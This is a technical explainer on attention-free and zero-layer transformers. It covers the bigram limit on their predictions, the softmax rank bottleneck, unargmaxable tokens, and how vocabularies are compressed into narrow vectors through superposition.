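# Superposition and Bottleneck Compression in Attention-Free Transformers

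## Transformers without attention and the narrow vector between input and output

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It does this with attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Without attention layers, an attention-free transformer can use only the current token to predict the next one, so it is a very weak language model.

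Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's weights what the network computes, still study transformers without attention because they share a property that makes larger transformers hard to interpret. Between input and output, all the information about a token has to fit in a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, so the tokens have to share those numbers. Some of this sharing is called superposition, which roughly means storing more features than the vector has dimensions, but not all compression is superposition.

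### One token, from input to output

The smallest attention-free model is the zero-layer transformer, which consists of only an embedding and an unembedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) uses it as the starting point for analyzing larger transformers. Here, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and d is the width of the vector between the embedding and the unembedding.

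Suppose the current token is "Barack", which is number 5,000 in the vocabulary. The input is then a one-hot vector t with V entries, all zero except for a 1 in place 5,000. The embedding matrix W_E has d rows and V columns, and multiplying it by t picks out column 5,000. So the embedding is a lookup table that holds one list of d numbers for each token.

That list, x = W_E t, is the residual stream. The name makes more sense in deeper models, where each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it. Here no layer adds anything and x arrives at the far end unchanged. The unembedding matrix W_U has V rows and d columns, one row per candidate next token. The dot product of x with a row gives that candidate's score, its logit. Up to this point the whole model is a product of two matrices:

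logits = W_U W_E t

Many language models tie the two matrices together by using the transpose of the embedding matrix, W_E, as the unembedding matrix, W_U (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The zero-layer model does not have to do this. Despite its name, W_U should not be expected to undo W_E, because the input "Barack" should produce a high score for "Obama", not for "Barack".

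The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of four tokens and logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change the probabilities.

The cross-entropy loss then scores the prediction. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. In the toy case the loss is 0.49 nats if the first token comes next and 2.49 nats if the third does. Training adjusts W_E and W_U to lower the average loss over a large body of text. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln V, which is 8.32 nats for a vocabulary of 4,096. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*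 (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a small transformer with a vocabulary of that size. Its loss started at 8.93 nats, slightly worse than a uniform guess, and fell to about 3.33 in training, with the help of an attention layer.

### Adding feed-forward layers

The second variant puts one or more feed-forward layers between the embedding and the unembedding. Such a layer also goes by the name MLP, for multilayer perceptron. It multiplies x by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies the result back down to d numbers and adds it to the residual stream:

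x′ = x + W_out ReLU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are constants that the model learns. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. The original transformer of 2017 had 512 dimensions in the residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and four neurons per dimension is still typical.

This variant is a normal stage in building a transformer. In *Implementing self-attention*, a teaching notebook from Calvin University, students trace through token embeddings and a single MLP before they get to attention. The variant differs from the "attention-only" transformers that take up most of Elhage and colleagues' paper, which have attention and no MLPs. Both kinds start from the zero-layer model.

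A feed-forward layer can compute functions that a product of two matrices cannot, but it brings in no new information. It applies the same weights at every position and takes only that position's vector as input. Most transformers also contain layer normalization, which rescales each vector separately to a standard mean and spread. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only part of a transformer block that takes input from other tokens.

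### The bigram ceiling

One of the paper's examples is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A model that has just read "cabinet" should predict "are" over "is", because the subject is "keys". In an attention-free transformer, no information about "keys" reaches that position. The model applies the same fixed weights to the one-hot vector for "cabinet" as it would after "He opened the cabinet", so it produces the same probabilities. However many feed-forward layers the model has, all its predictions fit in a table with one row per current token and one column per next token.

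It is easy to work out what the best such table contains. Let P(b | a) be the true frequency with which token b follows token a, and q(b | a) the probability that the model assigns. Grouping the text by current token, the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(next | current) + Σ_a P(a) KL( P(· | a) ‖ q(· | a) )

The first part is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains once the current token is known. It depends only on the text, not on the model's weights. The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and q, which measures their mismatch and is never negative and zero only when they agree. So the lowest possible loss is H(next | current), and a model reaches it only if q equals P for every token that occurs. The best possible output is the bigram table, the probabilities of each next token given only the current one.

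The target logit for each pair is ln P(b | a), plus any constant shared across a row. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe the optimal W_U W_E as an approximation to the bigram log-likelihood. A pair that never occurs would need a logit of minus infinity, so a real model can get close to the table but never match it exactly.

Suppose a token is followed by b half the time and by c the other half, and the earlier tokens always determine which. A model with context can reduce its loss there to zero, but an attention-free model, which sees only the current token, cannot get below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Word-level models based on counts show roughly how much context matters in real text. On a standard test with Wall Street Journal articles, a model that ignores context has a perplexity (e raised to the average loss in nats) of 962, which is a loss of 6.87 nats. Using one preceding word lowers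 the perplexity to 170 (5.14 nats), and using two lowers it to 109 (4.69 nats). These are results for particular models on a particular corpus, not measurements of the entropy itself, but they suggest that knowing the current word alone lowers the loss considerably.

Some transformers also add a position embedding to the token's vector. An attention-free model could then use the token's position, for instance that it is the fortieth in the text, but it still could not use any of the earlier words.

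### The other meaning of "attention-free"

In engineering, "attention-free" usually means that a model mixes positions by some method other than standard attention. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length of the text, and engineers have looked for methods that need less. In *An Attention Free Transformer*, Zhai, Talbott and colleagues (2021) replace the comparison with a weighted average. For each position, their layer averages vectors from across the whole sequence, using weights that depend on the content at each place and on learned position biases. It then multiplies the result entry by entry with a gate computed from the current position. The researchers note that this can be read as attention with as many heads (parallel attention units) as there are feature dimensions. On Enwik8, a test of character-by-character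 prediction, a 24-layer version scored 1.154 bits per character. A standard transformer of the same depth and width scored 1.130, and a model that saw only one character at a time would do far worse than either.

The gMLP architecture of Liu, Dai and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, mixes positions with a matrix that has one row and one column for each place in the sequence. The matrix entries are fixed after training, whereas attention recomputes its mixing weights for every text. Liu and colleagues observe that without this mixing step, the block reduces to an ordinary feed-forward layer, with no information passing between tokens. This is the second variant above. They start training close to that point, with the matrix near zero, and the model gradually learns to mix positions. After training, it predicts missing words about as well as a comparable transformer.

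Recurrent models and state-space models also avoid standard attention, instead carrying a running summary of the text from one token to the next. The boundaries between these families are loose. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) lists the Attention Free Transformer among layers that are recurrent or can be interpreted as recurrent, and *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) presents it as background to RWKV, a family of recurrent language models.

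One can tell the two senses of "attention-free" apart by changing an earlier word and checking whether a later prediction changes. The earlier word can affect later predictions in all of these engineered architectures, but not in a zero-layer transformer or one with only feed-forward layers. Only models without this influence face the bigram ceiling.

### Why study so weak a model

Most of a language model's internals are unlabeled, so a researcher has to find the features, the properties of the input that the model represents, before asking how one part affects another. Any method for finding them can go wrong. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes inputs and outputs, by contrast, as "hopefully" inherently interpretable. This seems true of a model that maps tokens to tokens, because entry (b, a) of W_U W_E is the amount that current token a adds to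 the logit of next token b, and anyone can look up which tokens those are.

One reason Turner, Wu and Batson give for working with a one-layer model is that the vocabulary labels both its inputs and its outputs, so doubts about whether they have found the right features apply only to the MLP. A zero-layer transformer has no MLP, so these doubts don't arise. Some of them do apply to the second variant, because its neurons have no labels.

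Unlike a full language model, an attention-free transformer also has a known ideal output, the bigram table. Anyone with the training text can estimate this table by counting pairs of adjacent tokens, then compare the model with it entry by entry, although the estimates for rare pairs are noisy.

Larger transformers still contain the zero-layer model. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the token's original embedding is still part of the final sum, and W_U W_E appears as a term in the equations of every transformer. Elhage and colleagues call this term the direct path. In larger models it is no longer the full bigram table, because other parts of the network handle some of the bigram prediction. They find that it often helps with pairs that general grammar does not explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for bigram prediction in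 trained language models and finds small subsets of the parameters that are both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction.

### Fifty thousand tokens in 768 numbers

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. The model that Turner, Wu and Batson trained has only 16 tokens per dimension, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

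Elhage and colleagues call a vector like this a bottleneck activation, meaning one with fewer dimensions than the vectors before and after it. In a full transformer, the residual stream is a bottleneck for much more than tokens. Halfway up a 50-layer model, by their count, the layers below contain a hundred neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and the layers above contain as many again that read from it. Attention heads write to it too, and it is hard to work out which of these components share which dimensions. In a zero-layer transformer, only tokens share the space, so any distortion the narrow vector causes in the output comes from squeezing tokens together.

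A zero-layer transformer with GPT-2 small's dimensions would have to approximate a bigram table of 50,257 × 50,257 entries, about 2.5 billion. Its two matrices, W_E and W_U, hold 77 million numbers in total, or one for every 33 entries, so it cannot store each entry separately. The product W_U W_E also has rank at most 768, which restricts the tables of logits the model can produce.

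## What an embedding and an unembedding can compute together

A zero-layer transformer computes only a table of logits, T = W_U W_E. Let e_a be the column of W_E for current token a, and u_b the row of W_U for next token b. Then the logit of b after a is u_b · e_a. The entries of T cannot change independently, because changing e_a shifts the logits of all next tokens after a, and changing u_b shifts the logit of b after every current token.

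The rank of a table is the smallest number of lists whose weighted sums can produce all its columns. Column a of T is W_U e_a, the sum of the d columns of W_U weighted by the entries of e_a. So T has rank at most d for any choice of W_U and embeddings.

### What training does to the table

With P for the true frequencies and q for the model's probabilities, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the logit of b after a is

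P(a) [ q(b | a) − P(b | a) ]

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the same expression for language models in general, with whole contexts in place of single tokens. Gradient descent raises the logit if the model predicts b too rarely after a and lowers it if too often, and the change is larger when a is common. If every logit could move freely, the updates would stop only when q equaled P everywhere, which is the bigram optimum that Elhage and colleagues describe.

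The logits cannot move freely, because training can only change the vectors. The gradient with respect to e_a is

P(a) [ Σ_b q(b | a) u_b − Σ_b P(b | a) u_b ]

This is zero when the average output vector under the model's predictions equals the average under the true frequencies. That equality imposes d conditions, while a probability distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free parameters. So e_a can settle at a point where many individual probabilities are wrong, as long as the errors cancel in the average.

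### The softmax bottleneck

To line T up with the bigram table, turn it on its side, so that each row holds the logits after one current token. This does not change the rank. The softmax turns a row into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from all its entries:

ln q(b | a) = u_b · e_a − z_a, where z_a = ln Σ_c exp(u_c · e_a)

Subtracting a constant from each row can add at most one to the rank, because all the subtracted rows are multiples of a row of ones. So the model's table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

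*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) derives a condition for an exact fit. Let A be the table of true log-probabilities, with every probability nonzero. The logit tables that reproduce the true distributions are A and any table made by adding a constant to each row of A, where the constant can differ between rows. The ranks of these tables differ by at most one. A model can match every distribution only if at least one of these tables has rank d or less, so if the rank of A is greater than d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong after at least one context.

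The result applies to networks of any depth that end in a single unembedding and a softmax, so adding feed-forward layers does not remove the limit. It assumes that the network can assign any vector to any context. A zero-layer transformer meets this condition because its embedding is a lookup table.

How much this matters depends on the rank of real language. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is very high, possibly as high as the vocabulary size, because next-word probabilities depend so finely on context. As evidence, they built a model that averages several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. The model lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This shows that averaging helped, but it is only indirect evidence about the rank of language.

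A more direct test suggests the opposite. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then gave each string and each next token its own vector of 2,560 numbers and trained all the vectors with cross-entropy. This is a zero-layer transformer with strings as input tokens. It matched the counted distributions far more closely than even the largest Pythia models did, so the rank limit explains little of the Pythia models' error on these strings.

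Izzo cautions that the low-rank structure might not persist with more strings. There were about 33 strings per dimension, while a zero-layer model the size of GPT-2 small has 65 tokens per dimension. Strings with only one observed continuation are also easy to fit, since two dimensions are in principle enough for any number of them. Single tokens usually have many continuations, so a full bigram table could be harder to fit.

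### The same factorization in word2vec

Word embeddings had raised a similar question earlier. The program word2vec learns two vectors for each word by telling real pairs of nearby words from pairs it makes up at random. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed which table this training factorizes. With enough dimensions, the dot product for a pair of words equals their pointwise mutual information, minus a constant that depends on the number of random pairs. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

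PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

If the pairs are adjacent tokens, the target of a zero-layer transformer is PMI plus the log of the next token's overall frequency: ln P(b | a) = PMI(a, b) + ln P(b). The added term varies along each row, so it affects the softmax, but representing it takes at most one extra dimension. One entry of every e_a can be fixed at 1, with ln P(b) in the matching entry of u_b. Levy and Goldberg also derive the target of noise-contrastive estimation, another training method, which is the log conditional probability minus a constant.

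When d is too small for an exact fit, it is tempting to assume that training finds the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of the target table. The SVD writes a table as a sum of rank-one tables, ordered by size, and keeping the d largest gives the best rank-d approximation in squared error. But squared error counts every cell equally, and cross-entropy does not. If δ(a, b) is the error in a logit, the loss above the bigram minimum is, for small errors, approximately

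½ Σ_a P(a) Var_b[ δ(a, b) ]

where the variance weights each next token b by P(b | a). An error therefore counts in proportion to how often the pair occurs, and an error shared by a whole row costs nothing.

Suppose the model can use one spare dimension to correct either a 1-nat error in a pair that makes up 1% of the text or 3-nat errors in a hundred pairs that each make up one ten-millionth of it. In unweighted squared error, the rare pairs together count 900 times as much as the common pair, but when squared errors are weighted by frequency, the common pair counts about 110 times as much as all the rare ones together.

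SVD and cross-entropy also handle pairs that never occur differently. The log-probability of such a pair is minus infinity, so an SVD requires replacing it with a finite number. Under cross-entropy, the pair raises the loss only through the probability the model assigns to it, and once the logit is low enough, its exact value hardly matters.

Levy and Goldberg compared SVD with word2vec's own training on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, measuring how far each ended from the best possible value of word2vec's objective. With 1,000 dimensions and one random pair per real pair, the SVD was 24% away and word2vec's training 7%. With fifteen random pairs, the figures were 265% and 6%. With one random pair and only 100 or 500 dimensions, the SVD came slightly closer than word2vec's training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the SVD ran on a table with the negative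 entries set to zero. Exact weighted factorization is computationally hard, so in practice one has to train by gradient descent.

### Ranking four tokens and giving them probabilities

The rank limit restricts probabilities much more than it restricts the model's top choice. One example is a language whose four tokens always repeat in the order A, B, C, D.

With d = 1, every vector is a single number and each logit is a product of two numbers. If e_a is positive, the token with the largest output number has the largest logit, and if e_a is negative, the token with the smallest output number does. The other two tokens can never have the largest logit, so the model gets at most two of the four transitions right.

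With d = 2, the four output vectors can sit at the corners of a square centered on the origin. Point each token's embedding at the output vector of its successor, and choose the lengths so that an embedding's norm times an output vector's norm is 5. The logits are then 5 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

| Current token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
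| B | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The last two rows are the first two with their signs flipped, so the table has rank 2. In every row the correct token gets about 98.7% of the probability, and the loss is 0.013 nats. Longer vectors would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

If the language is slightly noisy, so that the expected token follows 97% of the time and each of the other three follows 1% of the time, an exact fit needs the three unlikely tokens to have equal logits. That takes three dimensions, with the output vectors at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. On the square, the unlikely token opposite the expected one always has a lower logit than the other two. The best norm product for the square is ln 49, or about 3.89, which gives the expected token a probability of 96.04%, its two neighbors 1.96% each and the opposite token 0.04%. The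 model still ranks the expected token first every time, but the opposite token's probability is too small by a factor of 25. The loss is 0.196 nats, against a minimum of 0.168.

These probabilities satisfy the averaging condition from earlier. The average output vector's component along the direction of the right token is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96 under the true frequencies and 0.9604 − 0.0004 = 0.96 under the model.

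Godey and Artzi use a circle of this kind to prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability after every context, to any desired accuracy. As an embedding pointing at that token grows from zero length, the token's probability rises continuously from 1/V toward 1, so at some length it equals the correct value. In the noisy cycle, a norm product of about 4.18 gives the right token a probability of exactly 97%. The loss is then slightly higher, at 0.198 nats, because the opposite token gets even less probability than before. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result from the most likely token to the top m tokens. They show that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for rather large m, and they bound how many probabilities any trained matrix can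 specify.

Complete rankings are more restricted than top choices. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but in two dimensions at most 12 of them can occur. Each of the six pairs of tokens ties along a line through the origin, and six lines divide the plane into at most 12 sectors, with one order in each. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) illustrates this case.

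### Fifty thousand tokens on a circle

The same construction works for GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens. Two dimensions are enough to rank the right token first after every current token, but a large lead requires extremely long vectors. Neighbors on the circle are 2π/50,257 radians apart, or about 0.000125. The right token's lead over its neighbors is the norm product times one minus the cosine of that angle, which is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹. A lead of 10 nats therefore needs a norm product of about 1.3 billion, and doubling the vocabulary would roughly quadruple it.

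In 32-bit floating point, neighboring values near 1.3 billion are 128 apart, so a lead of 10 would be lost to rounding. Adding dimensions avoids this because the norms can be much smaller. Among 50,257 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest dot product between any two is about 0.2, so a norm product of around 13 would give the same lead.

Research on search engines offers a way to price the dimensions in between. In embedding-based retrieval, the system gives each query and each document a vector and ranks documents by dot product, just as a zero-layer transformer ranks next tokens. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a lower bound on the dimensions this takes. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and for every set of k documents out of n some query must score all k above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ.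 Then

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof shows that the queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. With k = 1, n = 50,257 and a gap of 1, the bound is 10 dimensions. So a model in which every token can lead by 10 nats at a norm product of 10 needs at least 10 dimensions.

Most tokens have several plausible successors, and a model may need to rank all of them above the other tokens. If each token has at most k plausible successors, 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough in principle. One construction numbers the tokens and gives token i the output vector (1, i, i², …, i²ᵏ). Each embedding holds the coefficients of a polynomial whose value at i is token i's logit. A polynomial of degree 2k can be positive at any k chosen token numbers and negative at all the other token numbers.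 But with three successors per token and GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the entries of the output vectors reach about 10²⁸. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same bound to models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, and questions whether gradient-based training could learn such a solution.

A robust solution needs more dimensions, though still far fewer than the number of tokens. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to get close to the largest margin possible in any number of dimensions. If every set of k items must be retrievable, about that many are also necessary. A bigram table has a weaker requirement, because only one set of likely successors per current token must be retrievable. These results cover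 which tokens score above the rest, not whether their probabilities are accurate.

### Tokens that can never come first

The circle works partly because all its output vectors have the same length. If the lengths differ, some tokens may be unable to rank first whatever the embedding is. For example, if the output vectors of A, B and C are at the corners of a triangle and D's is at its center, D's logit is always the average of the other three, so it can never be the largest. Because the exponential function is convex, D's probability can never exceed 1/4, however long the vectors are. The loss is therefore at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats, each time D comes next.

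*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves the general version. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors, its logit is a weighted average of their logits, so at least one of them always scores at least as high. Distinct vectors of equal length avoid the problem, because each has a larger dot product with itself than with any of the others.

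Some models add a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit, which changes the condition. When the vector entering the unembedding is zero, the token with the largest bias ranks first even if its output vector is inside the hull.

Demeter and colleagues looked for interior words in small recurrent language models. In one family, they counted 6,155 at 50 dimensions, 5,205 at 100 and 2,064 at 200. These counts are not very reliable, because the method was approximate and they tuned its threshold for each model until it classified at least 1,000 words as interior. The words it picked out did have low ceilings, though. In the 200-dimensional model, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities averaged only 0.1%, while a count-based trigram model averaged 12.5% on the 500 interior words with its own highest peaks.

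Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test that, for each token, uses linear programming either to find an input vector that ranks the token first or to prove that none exists. Because this test is slow, they first run a quick search that starts from the token's own output vector. Whenever another token ranks first, the search reflects the input across the plane where the two tokens' scores are equal, then checks again.

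They found no such tokens in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, and all 13 came from one group of 32 models with 512 dimensions. The affected tokens were mostly rare fragments and noise, such as stray characters, and were unlikely to affect translation quality. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no affected tokens in two more transformer language models.

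High dimension is probably the main reason. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions. But trained vectors are not random, as we see in the 13 translation models, so width alone does not guarantee that every token can come first. In a zero-layer transformer, the restriction affects the top choice only for tokens that are the most common successor of some other token. Many are not, but being inside the hull can still distort their probabilities.

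### Whether training finds these solutions

The circle and polynomial constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Godey and Artzi tested this with a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. Each token follows itself, so a zero-layer transformer with two dimensions could in principle predict the next token almost perfectly. They trained a much larger transformer, with a width of 576, on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabulary the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried.

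They argue that the output layer compresses the training signal. The gradient has one entry per vocabulary token at the logits, but only d entries after it passes back through W_U. Across GPT-2, Llama 3 and three other model families, this step removes 95–99% of the gradient's norm. *Softmax bottleneck* can now mean either this training problem or the limit on what a model can represent, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses the term for both.

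The loss of norm is less serious than it sounds, because the part that disappears points in directions in which no change to the hidden vector could move the logits, given the current W_U. The repeated-symbol experiment also has a confound, because the amount of training data stayed fixed while the vocabulary grew. Based on the listed training settings, each symbol appeared in about 625 sequences with the smallest vocabulary and about five with the largest. Some of the difficulty may come from this scarcity.

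The retrieval experiments avoid that problem because they train on every example at every step. Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, with no network, so that every possible pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the polynomial construction needs only five. Part of this gap comes from their loss function, InfoNCE, which is a softmax cross-entropy like the one that trains language models. Bangachev and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query–document pair separately. After 100,000 steps, vectors trained with the sigmoid loss separated relevant from irrelevant documents in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE needed.

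## When compression counts as superposition

A zero-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 small has to fit 50,257 tokens into vectors of 768 numbers. Whether this is superposition depends on what the model's features are, and nobody has a list of those features for a trained language model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features and training a small network to store them.

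### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Column W_i of W is the direction that represents feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, so before the ReLU the reading is

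‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other features whose directions overlap with W_i. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance the researchers choose.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving the d most important features orthogonal directions and ignoring the rest. This is essentially principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the d directions along which the data vary most. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. When the features were dense, the networks kept the top five, like the linear version. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important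 features.

The reason is visible with two features in one dimension, where feature 1 has direction +1 and feature 2 has direction −1. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.6, the readings are 0.6 and −0.6. The ReLU turns the second into 0, and the reconstruction is exact. The same holds if only feature 2 is active. But if both features are active, with values 0.6 and 0.5, h is 0.1 and the network outputs 0.1 and 0.

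Suppose two equally important features are each active with probability p. Ignoring one gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, even with the best constant guess for its value. Storing both in one dimension gives an average loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its loss is 19 times lower.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented some features and not others, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Networks above a critical width represented all of them. Every network, including the narrow ones, represented more features than it had dimensions.

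Their explanation is that ignoring a feature adds the same loss at any width, while storing it causes interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. They derive a critical width proportional to E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features, and their experimental results are consistent with this.

### Storing features and computing them

The toy model shows bottleneck superposition. One linear map compresses the features into a smaller space and another maps them back, with no nonlinearity in between. The features already exist before the bottleneck, which only has to store them well enough for later steps to recover them. The ReLU comes after the second map and reduces interference in the recovered values.

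Neuron superposition occurs immediately after a nonlinearity, when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. These features were not directions in the layer's input, so the layer must have computed them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to output the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. The standard method, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. A zero-layer transformer has no neurons, so only bottleneck superposition can occur in it.

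People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, but neurons can also look polysemantic without it. For example, a layer could compute x times y from the difference between (x + y)² and (x − y)², with some neurons approximating each square. A neuron that helps approximate (x + y)² would respond to large x and to large y, so it would look polysemantic to anyone testing the two inputs separately. Yet the layer handles only two features and has plenty of neurons for them.

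Low-rank compression such as PCA also represents many quantities with few numbers, but it relies on correlations between them. If a network receives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, one number is enough for both because they always move together. Superposition works best when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found that the two strategies trade off. In one experiment, a network stored three pairs of features in two dimensions, and the members of each pair were always active together. When the pairs were rarely active, the network placed the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became active more often, the members of each pair gradually merged into one direction, until the solution was equivalent to PCA.

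### One token at a time

Overlapping directions can cause two kinds of error. In alternating interference, feature A is active and B is not, but the reading for B is still nonzero. In simultaneous interference, both are active and the network has to separate their contributions. If two independent features are each active 1% of the time, exactly one is active about 2% of the time and both are active only 0.01% of the time. The toy network mostly learns to handle alternating interference and makes errors when both features are active.

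If each token counts as a feature, collisions never happen in a zero-layer transformer. The input is one-hot, so exactly one of the 50,257 features is active, always with value 1. Elhage and colleagues split the toy model's loss by the number of active features in the input. Only the term for one active feature applies here, and a negative overlap adds nothing to that term because the ReLU removes it.

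However, a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 directions without positive overlaps, arranged as 768 pairs of opposites. Most of GPT-2's tokens must therefore have a positive overlap with some other token.

In a zero-layer transformer, the softmax suppresses interference, as the ReLU does in the toy model. Suppose each token has one fixed successor, the output vectors are random unit vectors, and each embedding has length 15 and points at the output vector of the right successor. The right token's logit is then 15, and the other 50,256 logits scatter around zero with a typical size of about 0.54. After the softmax, the right token has 98.3% of the probability. It would have 98.5% if those other logits were all exactly zero, so interference raises the loss by only about 0.002 nats.

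Unlike a ReLU with a negative bias, which can output exactly zero, the softmax gives every wrong token some probability. A token whose output vector overlaps with the right one by 0.22 gets 27 times the probability it would have without the overlap. In this example, that probability is still less than one in 100,000.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analyze a similar setup, in which the final vector points at the output vector of the right token. They find that the width-dependent part of the loss is proportional to the sum of squared overlaps. Longer vectors would make this loss as small as desired, but they would also make every prediction nearly certain. As Liu and colleagues point out, real text often allows several continuations, which limits how long the vectors should be.

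Small overlaps are not strictly necessary, as the circle in Godey and Artzi's proof shows, but without them the vectors have to be extremely long.

### How much 50,257 directions must overlap

The Welch bound gives a minimum for the overlaps. Take n unit vectors in d dimensions and write their dot products in an n × n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues sum to n. The table has rank at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero, and their squares must sum to at least n²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries gives

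mean squared overlap ≥ (n − d) / ( d (n − 1) )

The largest overlap is at least the square root of this. For n = 50,257 and d = 768, that is 0.0358.

Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√768, or 0.0361. Their mean squared overlap is within 1.5% of the minimum possible, so training can hardly reduce it. There is more room to reduce the largest overlap, which is about 0.22 among 1.26 billion random pairs, the number of token pairs here. That is six times the Welch bound.

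A set of vectors reaches the bound on the largest overlap only if it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning that all pairs overlap equally and the vectors cover all dimensions evenly. Liu and colleagues note that such a frame can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors in d dimensions. For 768 dimensions the limit is 295,296, well above the vocabulary size of 50,257. But real-valued frames of this kind exist only for certain combinations of the number of vectors and dimensions. Except in a few simple cases, the reciprocal of the bound has to be an odd integer. Here it is 27.93, so the 50,257 vectors can't reach the bound exactly.

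These numbers are for pairs of features, which are all that matter when only one feature is active. When several are active, their interference adds up. With random directions in 768 dimensions and 50 active features of equal strength, the interference on an inactive feature has a typical size of √(50/768), or 0.26, which is more than the worst single pair contributes.

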